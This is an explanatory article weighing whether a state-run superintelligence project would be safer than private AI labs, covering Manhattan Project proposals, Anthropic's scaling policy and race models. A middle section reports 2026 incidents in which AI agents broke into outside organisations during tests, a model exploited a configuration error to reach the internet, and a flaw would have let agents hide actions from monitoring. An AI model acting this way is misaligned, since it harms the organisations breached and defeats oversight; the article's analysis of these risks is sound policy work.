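# Whether a Government-Led Singularity Project Could Be Run Safely

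## What is a government-led Singularity project, and does one exist?

A government-led Singularity project would be a state programme to build AI that far exceeds human ability. No state has announced one, but since 2023 several writers, an advisory commission of the US Congress and the head of a leading AI company have proposed, predicted or spoken well of the idea. Most of them had the United States in mind, and the usual comparison is with the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Supporters think a government would build such AI more responsibly than a handful of competing companies. Critics expect politics to compromise the programme's safety through lobbying, rivalry with other states, or a leader who wants the AI for himself.

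No government-led Singularity project exists to inspect, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of arguments, formal models, the record of earlier state programmes (mainly nuclear weapons and spaceflight) and governments' dealings with AI companies in 2025 and 2026.

### The basic terms

The Singularity, or intelligence explosion, is a hypothesised period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that they soon far exceed human ability. The mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work would also design better machines than people can, and those machines would design even better ones. Progress speeds up if the AI systems doing the research get better faster than the remaining problems get harder. It slows down if the problems get harder faster than the systems improve, or if chips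 and time for experiments run short.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. Most proposals for a state project target AGI, although the worry behind them is usually the superintelligence that might follow soon after.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump issued an executive order that adopted "super intelligence" as the term for artificial intelligence in general, Hindustan Times reported. A US federal body with "Super Intelligence" in its name may therefore deal with any kind of AI, and does not necessarily plan to build superintelligence.

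Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its legitimate overseers intend. A system that reliably obeys someone who stole it is not aligned in this sense.

A project's safety goals are to keep the AI under human control, prevent catastrophic misuse, and stop when it can ensure neither. Stopping is the hardest goal for any organisation to accept, because it means giving up the work it exists to do, at least for a while. It also requires someone to have pause authority, the recognised power to halt the training or use of a model.

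### Degrees of state control

A project is government-led if a state sets its goals, holds its main resources and decides on the training and use of its models, regardless of who employs the staff. The main resources are money, data centres, chips and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Most arrangements between governments and AI companies do not meet this definition.

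| Arrangement | What the state gets | Who decides what to train | Government-led? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Promises, information, early access | The company | No |
| Contract for a service | Use of a model on agreed terms | The company | No |
| Equity stake | Shares, dividends, perhaps votes | The company's board | Only if the state controls the board and uses that control |
| Compulsory regulation | Power to demand reports and tests, or to forbid a release | The company, within legal limits | No |
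| Compulsory direction | Power to order work or take over resources | The state, for the work it orders | Yes, if the orders cover the training of the most advanced models |
| Single state project | One programme that absorbs the leading laboratories or replaces them | The state | Yes |

The United States has recently moved between positions in the upper half of this table. President Biden's executive order on AI put mandatory duties on developers. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and on 2 June 2026 he signed an order with a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models (the most capable ones) before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Government contracts with AI companies have meanwhile grown. In May 2026 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon, announced agreements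 with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A customer that large has influence over its suppliers, but they still decide which models to train next.

An equity stake does not necessarily give a government control of a company. When the US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it took no seat on the board. Proposals for public stakes in AI companies raise the same issue, because a share of the profits does not by itself give the government a say over training.

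When a government has compulsory powers over a company, it can be hard to tell whether the project is government-led. A regulator with pause authority can forbid a training run, which is a great deal of power, but it does not lead the project because it cannot tell the company what to build instead. A government that orders a company to train a particular model, and specifies where and for what use, is leading the project even if the company still employs every engineer.

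Centralisation means merging a country's or an alliance's frontier AI development into one project. It is often discussed together with state control, but either can happen without the other. Companies could merge without a government in charge, and a government could run two competing projects, although few people who want a state project have that in mind.

### From a quarrel about regulation to a "Manhattan Project"

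The early argument about government and the Singularity concerned laws. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, criticized the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence for ignoring the political process. The Institute was a small research charity trying to work out how to build a "Friendly" AI. Hibbard quoted its claim that if anyone got Congress to enforce rules on AI, the rules would be "completely unworkable". The Institute also thought regulation unnecessary, because it expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who it thought were the most likely to handle the problem well.

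Hibbard replied that the owners of the computers running the most powerful AIs would choose the AIs' values, not the researchers. Researchers would have the ideas, but these would pass to wealthy organisations through publication, employment or sale, or because a government seized them, as he said had happened to cryptography research in the 1970s. The computers would cost five billion dollars each, and corporations that owned them would choose profit, while governments would choose political and military power. He thought people who already held power would see the Singularity coming and try to steer it in their own favour. Only a strong public movement, working through elected government, could force the builders to serve everyone, and Hibbard wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules.

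He also complained that the Institute's guidelines relied on terms such as "good", "valid" and "programmers' intentions" without setting rigorous standards for them, so whoever employed the programmers could decide what the terms meant. The same complaint applies to any safety charter.

Neither side proposed that the state build the AI itself. Hibbard lists governments among the builders who will design an AI to serve their own interests, yet he relies on government to restrain the builders. That can work while the regulator and the builder are different bodies with different interests, but in a government-led project the regulator would have to restrain its own government.

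The exchange also exposed a lasting disagreement. Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, suggested that the two camps differed mainly over how quickly the Singularity would develop. A legislature can cope with a change that takes decades, but if the change takes months, a law will probably come too late. In 2003 that was a reason to leave matters to good researchers. Twenty years later, other writers with the same worry about speed concluded that the state should run the work itself.

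Samuel Hammond, an economist, was one of them. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) he argued that policymakers had no time for the usual rounds of consultation between agencies. His project would have five functions:

- bring the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols;
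- build government-owned data centres under the highest security, physically cut off from outside networks;
- compel the companies to collaborate on alignment research, and require that they train and test risky models in those secure facilities;
- give academic researchers access to the insides of large models;
- provide computing for the government's own AI.

Hammond sorted the companies' work into tiers modelled on the safety levels for biological laboratories. Low-risk work, which he thought included nearly all existing products, would continue undisturbed. Companies that wanted to train models somewhat stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would have to disclose their plans, accept outside audits and keep the weights closed. The largest training runs could take place only in the government's data centres, under official oversight and partly on a shared roadmap. Only this top tier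 comes close to a government-led project in the sense used above, because the middle tier regulates projects that companies still run themselves.

Hammond's project would advance AI capabilities, despite the word "safety" in his title. He wanted the government to train models at a scale beyond what any company would pay for, so that researchers could encounter the dangers years early and under secure conditions. He admitted that this risked going straight to a superintelligence. He argued that if alignment is as hard as the pessimists think, either humanity is doomed anyway or the project will produce hard evidence for shutting itself down. A shutdown would depend on officials being willing to stop after spending billions, while other countries continued their work.

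In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He insisted that his main claim was descriptive, but he also thought a state project was the least bad option, chiefly for reasons of security and command. He allowed that regulation might be enough if AI developed slowly. Hammond had spoken of several billion dollars, whereas Aschenbrenner wrote of trillions and of a core team of a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site.

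His account of the legal form shows how little formal nationalisation a state project would need. The relationship might resemble the one between the Pentagon and Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The cloud companies, the laboratories and the government might set up a joint venture, or the laboratories might "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) agree to merge into a national effort. Although this would formally be contracting, the state would control the funding and choose the goals, so the project would be government-led. Who decides on training runs is therefore a better sign of such a project than who owns the shares.

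In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended that Congress establish and fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission wanted long-term contracts and money for the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The recommendation was not binding, and it matters mainly because it shows how the use of the Manhattan Project analogy had changed in eighteen months. Hammond had wanted a crash programme to learn whether advanced AI could be controlled, whereas the commission's stated purpose was to reach AGI before China, and its recommendation set no safety conditions.

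Support for a government-led project in 2026 came from people who agree on little else. In March Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, remarked that a government project to build AGI might be better. In the autumn the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for the United States to nationalise the AI companies without paying their owners. Readers who had in mind the French nationalisations of the 1980s, in which the state paid industry heavily, took his first column for a bailout plan, so he explained himself in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026). He treats the matter as one of sovereignty, arguing that a few untrustworthy men control a technology that some of their own researchers think might kill everyone, and that the public should use the Defense Production Act to take it from them. Aschenbrenner wanted the state in charge so that the United States would win a race, whereas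 Ackerman wants to break the power of an oligarchy that he sees embedding itself in the security state. A project that had to satisfy both men would face a dispute over its goals from the start.

### What exists in December 2026

The Genesis Mission is the nearest thing the United States has to a large state-run AI programme. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, directing the government to work with technology companies and universities to turn federal data into scientific discoveries (Beaumont, 2025, *Trump orders 'Genesis Mission' for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs*). The order sets up an American Science and Security Platform, which CIO Dive described as combining high-performance computing, AI models, secure access to federal datasets and tools for AI-assisted experiments. The Energy Secretary leads it.

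The state chose Genesis's goal and holds its resources, so the project does well on the test of control. It fails on aim, because its purpose is to use AI for science and nothing in the reported order makes it a programme to build superintelligence. A future government that wanted such a programme would already have some of what it needed, though, since Hammond had also pictured secure federal computing under the Department of Energy.

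Relations with the frontier companies run on promises. At the end of September 2026 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord, which he called "morally binding". iDNES.cz, a Czech news site, listed what the companies undertook to do:

- introduce robust internal controls that track what their AI can do;
- set up internal teams for the task;
- work with independent outside auditors;
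- create an independent committee to oversee the teams.

The agreement is voluntary. Under it, the industry would in effect police itself, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, described its mandate as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

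The leaked charter directs the Force to work against both "overregulation" and "regulatory capture". Capture is the lasting diversion of a public body from its stated purpose to the purposes of a narrower group, agency, leader or state, and regulatory capture usually means that an industry controls its own regulator. The charter also leaves the laboratories ultimately responsible for the risks and opportunities of their models, according to Mia Armitage in a Hindi-language explainer for the news site Webdunia. That clause is strong evidence that the government does not mean to run the project, because a government that did would be unlikely to make someone else responsible for the models.

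The Force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October. This started a 120-day clock that would run out on 12 February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The members agreed to commission a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Michael is to build a system for laboratories to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). The charter also raises the question of whether such reports should be legally required, though the members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting.

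Clayton had already rejected a pause in developing more advanced models. In an interview on 30 September, he called super intelligence "a national security issue" and argued that the United States should not back away while other countries go ahead, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Critics in Congress worry that the Force can do too little. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authorisation, Hindustan Times reported.

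On 3 December members of the Force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set deadlines for the Accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have had an independent committee of the board review their compliance by then. American officials now discuss alignment with companies and set deadlines for work on it. But the companies hire the auditors, the committees belong to their own boards, and the Force has no power of its own to stop a training run if a company misses a deadline.

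China's government plans and pays for a good deal of AI work. A 2017 State Council plan aimed to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and public money supports research institutes, including one in Beijing devoted to general AI. But the best-known Chinese models come from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Aschenbrenner thought the Chinese Communist Party would probably launch a formidable AGI effort of its own, but this remains a prediction. Public sources cannot rule out a classified project in either country.

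No government-led Singularity project exists on the public record. Aschenbrenner's forecast has not failed, because his window runs to 2028, but the merger, the secure site and the trillions from Congress have not materialized. He also expected governments to start late and badly. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the government set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, but the full-scale bomb effort began only in December 1941. A task force that is due to commission a study could be a similar first step, or it could equally lead to nothing more.

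### Two separate questions

If a state started such a project, whether it kept the safety goals would depend on who could change them, who would gain if they were weakened, and whether an official with the authority to pause the project would do so while a rival seemed close behind. Governments have run big technical programmes before, and their history offers some evidence.

Keeping the goals might not be enough. A project could take every precaution its managers knew of and still fail, because nobody has shown how to align a superintelligence. It could also succeed at home while another country's programme, or someone who had stolen a copy of the weights, ignored the precautions. Even a superintelligence under human control could be dangerous. If it did exactly what one president ordered, it might give that president a decisive advantage, a lead in capability large enough to overpower all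 rivals, including the courts and the voters.

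## Why might a government be safer than private companies?

Supporters of a state project believe that a government could do four things that competing companies cannot do reliably: end the race between domestic laboratories, apply one pause rule to all of them, keep the model weights from foreign intelligence services, and hold enormous power with some legitimacy. Aschenbrenner argued for the first three in 2024, and Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has since set out the fourth. Supporters can hold these views without believing that officials understand AI better than engineers do.

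### The affirmative case

Competition may push private laboratories to move faster than any of them wants. Suppose a laboratory's tests suggest that its next model might be unsafe, and that three more months of work would settle the matter. If the laboratory waits, it may lose customers and researchers to a rival that does not wait and whose model may be no safer. Every laboratory has the same reason not to wait, and Aschenbrenner feared that competition would push them to "simply race through the intelligence explosion". If the country had only one project, a three-month delay would only shorten its lead over foreign programmes. Aschenbrenner called this choosing to "spend some of our lead", and noted that separate companies could do it only by coordinating.

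Rivals that coordinate can run into competition law. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, mentions a petition for an antitrust exemption on safety grounds and calls it "dubious". A single project would not need such an exemption.

When several companies each judge from their own evidence whether to pause, the least cautious one sets the pace for the rest. A state project with one chain of command could set a single threshold for every training run. A regulator with the authority to pause training could also bind every company, so this argument alone supports regulation as much as a state project. Aschenbrenner favored a state project because he thought regulation was too slow. In his example, a project's alignment measurements have become ambiguous, and its leaders are considering a three-month delay when they learn that China has stolen the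 weights and is racing ahead. Safety standards that took years to pass through a bureaucracy would not help them decide what to do.

He was "not confident that a government project would be competent" in such a crisis, yet he wanted the state in charge "regardless of the Administration". These positions are hard to reconcile, because if safety depends on difficult decisions made within weeks, it matters a great deal who makes them.

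Aschenbrenner argued that other precautions fail if a model's weights are stolen. A pause at home achieves little if a foreign intelligence service has copied the weights and continues development. He thought that probably no private company could withstand China's intelligence services at full effort. A serious defence would involve strict vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, work in secure government-style facilities, limits on leaving the job, and physical protection of the data centres. He also worried about insiders, because a laboratory that does not vet its staff may not notice if one goes rogue.

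Private companies may need government help to protect their model weights from theft. Anthropic (2026) cited a report on this problem by RAND, a research organisation. RAND judged that meeting its SL5 standard, which aims to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. But a government can help guard a company's data centre without running the company, and a state project can have spies too, as the Manhattan Project did.

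Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) makes the argument from authority. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whom the system obeys when its written instructions are unclear or need changing, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If an intelligence explosion follows, the board soon controls a superintelligence and, unless someone stops it quickly, gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. It would then be a world government for practical purposes, though it could choose to hand power back to other institutions.

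Nobody designed company boards to handle political power or tested them at it. If the AI obeys the chief executive, Forethought thinks autocracy is likely. If it obeys the company's formal rules, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it once the AI is powerful enough. Even if the rules held, the largest shareholders would have the final say, and they represent a small part of society. Democratic government has a long record of handling political power, and a better claim to it. Aschenbrenner similarly pointed to courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders. He wrote that the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably a reference to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023.

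Anthropic treats its own leadership as a possible source of danger. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, recommends that once AI can automate research, companies across the industry have controls strong enough to stop even their chief executives from getting around the rules on AI use.

Forethought also observed that a private company is the builder least likely to become a world government, which weakens the case for a government-led project. A company's own government has more force than the company does, and can watch it and seize it. A government-led project is restrained only by its own country's institutions, which it might come to overpower, and by the threats of foreign states. A fair comparison therefore weighs a government's control over a company against the control that laws and voters have over a government. Forethought said it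 was not making an all-things-considered case for state control, but added that a government would probably step in anyway once a company came close to AGI, and that a hasty takeover would be worse than a planned one.

### How far companies restrained themselves in 2026

The case for a government project rests on the assumption that companies will not restrain themselves enough. Anthropic is a useful test because it had promised more restraint than most. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of AI capability to the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research centre GovAI, describes the old policy as including a commitment to pause. According to Anthropic's changelog, the 2024 version kept the company's "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", wording that makes no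 exception for what rivals do.

Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also found its capability thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic had also hoped that its thresholds would prompt federal action, but they had not.

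The version in force since July 2026 sets out what the company will do in three situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or that have sharply accelerated AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
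- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.
- If a competitor introduces a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The list omits a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic says that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the list, but it makes no promise. A pause would hurt the company most in such a race, but might also be most needed then. A government could close this gap at home by stopping the careless rival too, but it could not do this abroad. A national project in a close race with a careless foreign one would face Anthropic's dilemma on a larger scale, and could easily make the same exception for itself.

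Many observers saw the change as a broken promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now considered laboratories' safety commitments worthless. Others doubted that such pledges had ever required a laboratory to stop while others continued. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, participants argued over how much weight to give earlier talk of "escape clauses". If informed readers could not agree on what the promise required, it was a weak restraint even before Anthropic withdrew it.

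In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Townhall reported that more than 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories then signed a letter asking the industry to "pace the frontier".

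In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after tightening its security and cutting off internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI was reviewing its models' past activity more broadly, and it has told over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

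On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This was a narrower step than OpenAI's, because a company can halt general release and still train models and use them internally.

These pauses count in the companies' favour. Both companies gave up time, and probably money, though no law required it, and OpenAI stopped the training itself. But OpenAI stopped only after its systems had escaped, and then decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. Its pause lasted a month at most and did not oblige any competitor to stop. Aschenbrenner predicted something close to this of private laboratories. However, a state project could have let its agents escape through the same configuration error. The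 public learned about OpenAI's weaknesses partly because outside evaluators were free to publish them, which a classified programme might not allow.

### Would one project be safer than several?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson took up this question in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They examined how centralising Western AGI development would affect racing, the concentration of power and information security. They count both merging projects and closing all but the leading one as centralisation.

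They accept that one project would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still race each other, and regulation could slow several companies down without a merger. A merger would also end the competition that improves safety. Competing companies have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products, provided customers want them and can tell the difference.

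The record since then partly supports them. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within months of its first policy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that when recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, who quotes this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but sees serious drawbacks. He thinks that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence itself, encourages its rivals to race on capabilities as well as safety, and that the safety standard it sets is still far too low. Competition seems to have spread the less demanding precautions, such as published frameworks and filters against requests for help with bioweapons. It did not spread a willingness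 to stop, and Anthropic cited competition when it withdrew its own pledge to do so.

A government project could either reduce or intensify racing between the United States and China. Pooling all American chips might give the United States a larger lead, which would leave more room to slow down later. Moving faster at first could therefore reduce racing at the dangerous stage. But China might respond by centralising too, or by trying to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and a loss of new ideas could also cancel out the gain from pooling chips. And if the government had created the project to beat China, its leaders might find it harder to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

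Hadshar and Davidson worry most about power. They describe three ways in which a merger would concentrate it:

- With no competing laboratory, fewer people outside the project would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing.
- The project could keep its best models for itself, because no rival would be forcing it to sell access. Everyone else would fall further behind.
- The project and the government would become less independent of each other. There is only one president, and he can work more closely with one project than with five.

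Good design could soften these effects. The project might let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. The law might limit its right to make money, lobby politicians or invest in the media, and require it to publish its capabilities and risk analyses. Hadshar and Davidson object that such limits would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company with competitors loses customers if it stops selling good products, whatever its managers intend, but a monopoly could stop sharing access without any loss if it got the rule changed. The people running the project would be best placed to change that rule, and their influence would grow with each new model. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks, and they had seen no convincing answer.

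A single government project could be easier to secure than several companies because it would have fewer systems to defend, more money to defend them, and the government's best protection. But it would also be a more attractive target, and might provoke serious attacks before its defences were ready. If it became large enough, it might employ more people and occupy more buildings than the separate companies had, giving spies more ways in. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralisation would protect model weights better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended target and would have even more reason to try. They think the US government could protect several companies instead. Critics reply that a thief would only need to steal from the least secure company.

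They conclude that centralising is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but they call this very uncertain and list several ways they could be wrong. The most important concerns the chance of losing control of the AI. Both authors put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many others in the field do. If AI takes over, how people had divided power among themselves no longer matters, so a reader who thinks a takeover is likely should worry more about racing and less about monopoly.

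A simple probability argument also favours a single project. If five projects each have an independent 5 per cent chance of building an uncontrollable superintelligence, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for one equally careful project. The gap is narrower for real projects, which are not independent because they use similar methods and may fail in the same way. A single project might also be less careful. On these figures, it would be safer only if its own risk stayed below 23 per cent, and a secretive monopoly in a race with China might exceed that.

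Hadshar and Davidson care more about getting a good version of either arrangement than about the number of projects. One of their suggestions is a central project that only trains large base models and tests them for danger, then shares models nearly as good as its best with several companies that adapt and sell them. Another keeps the companies separate but requires them to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. This second option would put every company under the same pause rule while still letting several of them build models. Both options depend on a competent government, so a country that would run a state project badly would probably regulate companies badly too.

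### Is a state project inevitable?

Aschenbrenner held that the government is bound to take over in the end, so preparing it to do the job well is more useful than arguing about whether it should. In 2024 Maxwell Tabarrok, a writer on economics and technology, accepted most of his premises but rejected this conclusion. He agreed that investment in AI would grow enormously, that it would produce AGI, and that armies would depend on the result. But he noted that armies also depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computers, which governments mostly buy from private industry, often as one customer among many.

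Tabarrok argued that governments need to keep only the last steps of weapons production secret. A B-2 bomber needs jet engines and electric power, but an enemy who has both still lacks the blueprints and the particular engineers. Nuclear weapons are the exception, since the state controls an unusually large part of their production. Tabarrok thought a frontier model resembled electricity rather than a finished bomb, because it would be a general input that the armed forces would combine with their own secret data and tools. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out another difference between AI and the bomb. The US government started the bomb project and oversaw it throughout, whereas it would have to take AI over from companies that already sell it. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray.

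The best reply to Tabarrok is that model weights are easier to steal than a factory. A thief who copies them gets the result of all the training and can often add his own tools cheaply. If training is the expensive and difficult part, the secret worth guarding exists before any military application is built, and a government that guards only those applications leaves it exposed. The Hugging Face attack gives this reply some support, because OpenAI's agents broke into an outside company during a test without needing a secret military component.

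Still, the reply only shows that a government would want tight control over weights and data centres, which it could get by contract or regulation. Hadshar and Davidson add that rising costs need not leave only one company building AGI. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two companies could split the revenue and both make a profit. The leader also need not pull so far ahead that no other project matters. The government could make the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute.

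Events up to December 2026 fit Tabarrok's view better than Aschenbrenner's, since the White House responded to the summer's break-ins with a voluntary accord. But Aschenbrenner expected a late start and thought that some shock would end the hesitation. He thought the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories was fairly likely to be a major factor, and mentioned frightening demonstrations of AI, such as a system that helps novices make bioweapons or hacks critical systems on its own. He compared this to the spring of 2020, when American officials went from dismissing the coronavirus to shutting down the country within a few weeks.

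## Would rivalry between states push safety aside?

Proposals to slow AI development usually meet the objection that another country would continue anyway. Carl Shulman addressed this objection in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009). Several authors had called for regulation to give safety work more time, and some believers in the Singularity replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat such regulation, citing the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. Shulman discussed how AI differs from nuclear weapons, and later returned to the question with Stuart Armstrong in an abstract for the book *Singularity Hypotheses*.

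Shulman and Armstrong did not expect automated weapons to upset the balance between leading states, because a country with slightly worse drones can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. They worried instead about the speed of an intelligence explosion. A state that started one a few months before its rival might soon be many technological generations ahead, and that lead could let it safely disarm even a nuclear power. Countries have led their rivals by more than a few months before. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project and Britain had taken part in it.

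The atomic bomb is a poor guide to how leaders would treat the risk of an AI accident. Nuclear weapons threaten the world mainly when someone uses them, whereas advanced AI might cause a catastrophe while its builders are still developing it. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a test could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, but their calculations suggested that this was extremely unlikely. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that history offers little evidence on whether leaders would delay a decisive military advantage to avoid a larger risk of global catastrophe.

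They also described how speed and safety could conflict. With more computing power, AI systems could work faster or in greater numbers, which would speed up research but leave people unable to supervise it in detail. An accident would threaten everyone, while the benefits of finishing first would go to the winner. The states most optimistic or most careless about the risk would be more likely to take the lead.

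### How fear of a rival affects a project

The philosopher David Chalmers once discussed the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. They agreed that, despite the risks, the US government would not try to prevent the creation of advanced AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to create it first. The forum essay *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* quotes his account of this reasoning, in which American AI carries risks but the risks of Chinese AI are "far greater".

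A conversation at one academy is weak evidence, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that officials might reason the same way. Dan Hendrycks is a safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and say leaders might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

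A government that fears a rival will also hide its project's work. Secrecy makes the research harder to steal or sabotage, but it keeps outside scientists from checking the precautions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that secrecy hinders public debate about the risks, and that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Secrecy can also increase the fear that led to it. Spies can count planes and missiles, but AI capabilities are hard to measure even for the people who build the systems, so each government may think the other is further ahead than it is.

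As Hadshar and Davidson warned, a project founded to beat China may find it hard to pause. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing as acting mainly to reach AGI faster than others. A state that races will avoid rules that slow its own work and will try to slow its competitors. The paper quotes the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win.

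Suppose Congress funds a project on those terms, and its director asks for a six-month pause because a safety test gave an ambiguous result. The director would be easy to blame if China caught up during the pause, and nobody could know for certain whether the pause had prevented a disaster. A director who wants to keep the job therefore has a reason to call the test result acceptable.

### A model of the race

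*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to create the first powerful AI. The competing teams can be companies or states.

- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and m, with every value equally likely. (The paper writes m as μ.)
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
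- A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins. At e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

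In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, because developers know what resources they have but not how hard the AI is to build. All n teams then face the same choice, so they settle on the same equilibrium safety level s, at which no team would gain by changing its own choice. Each team wins with probability 1/n.

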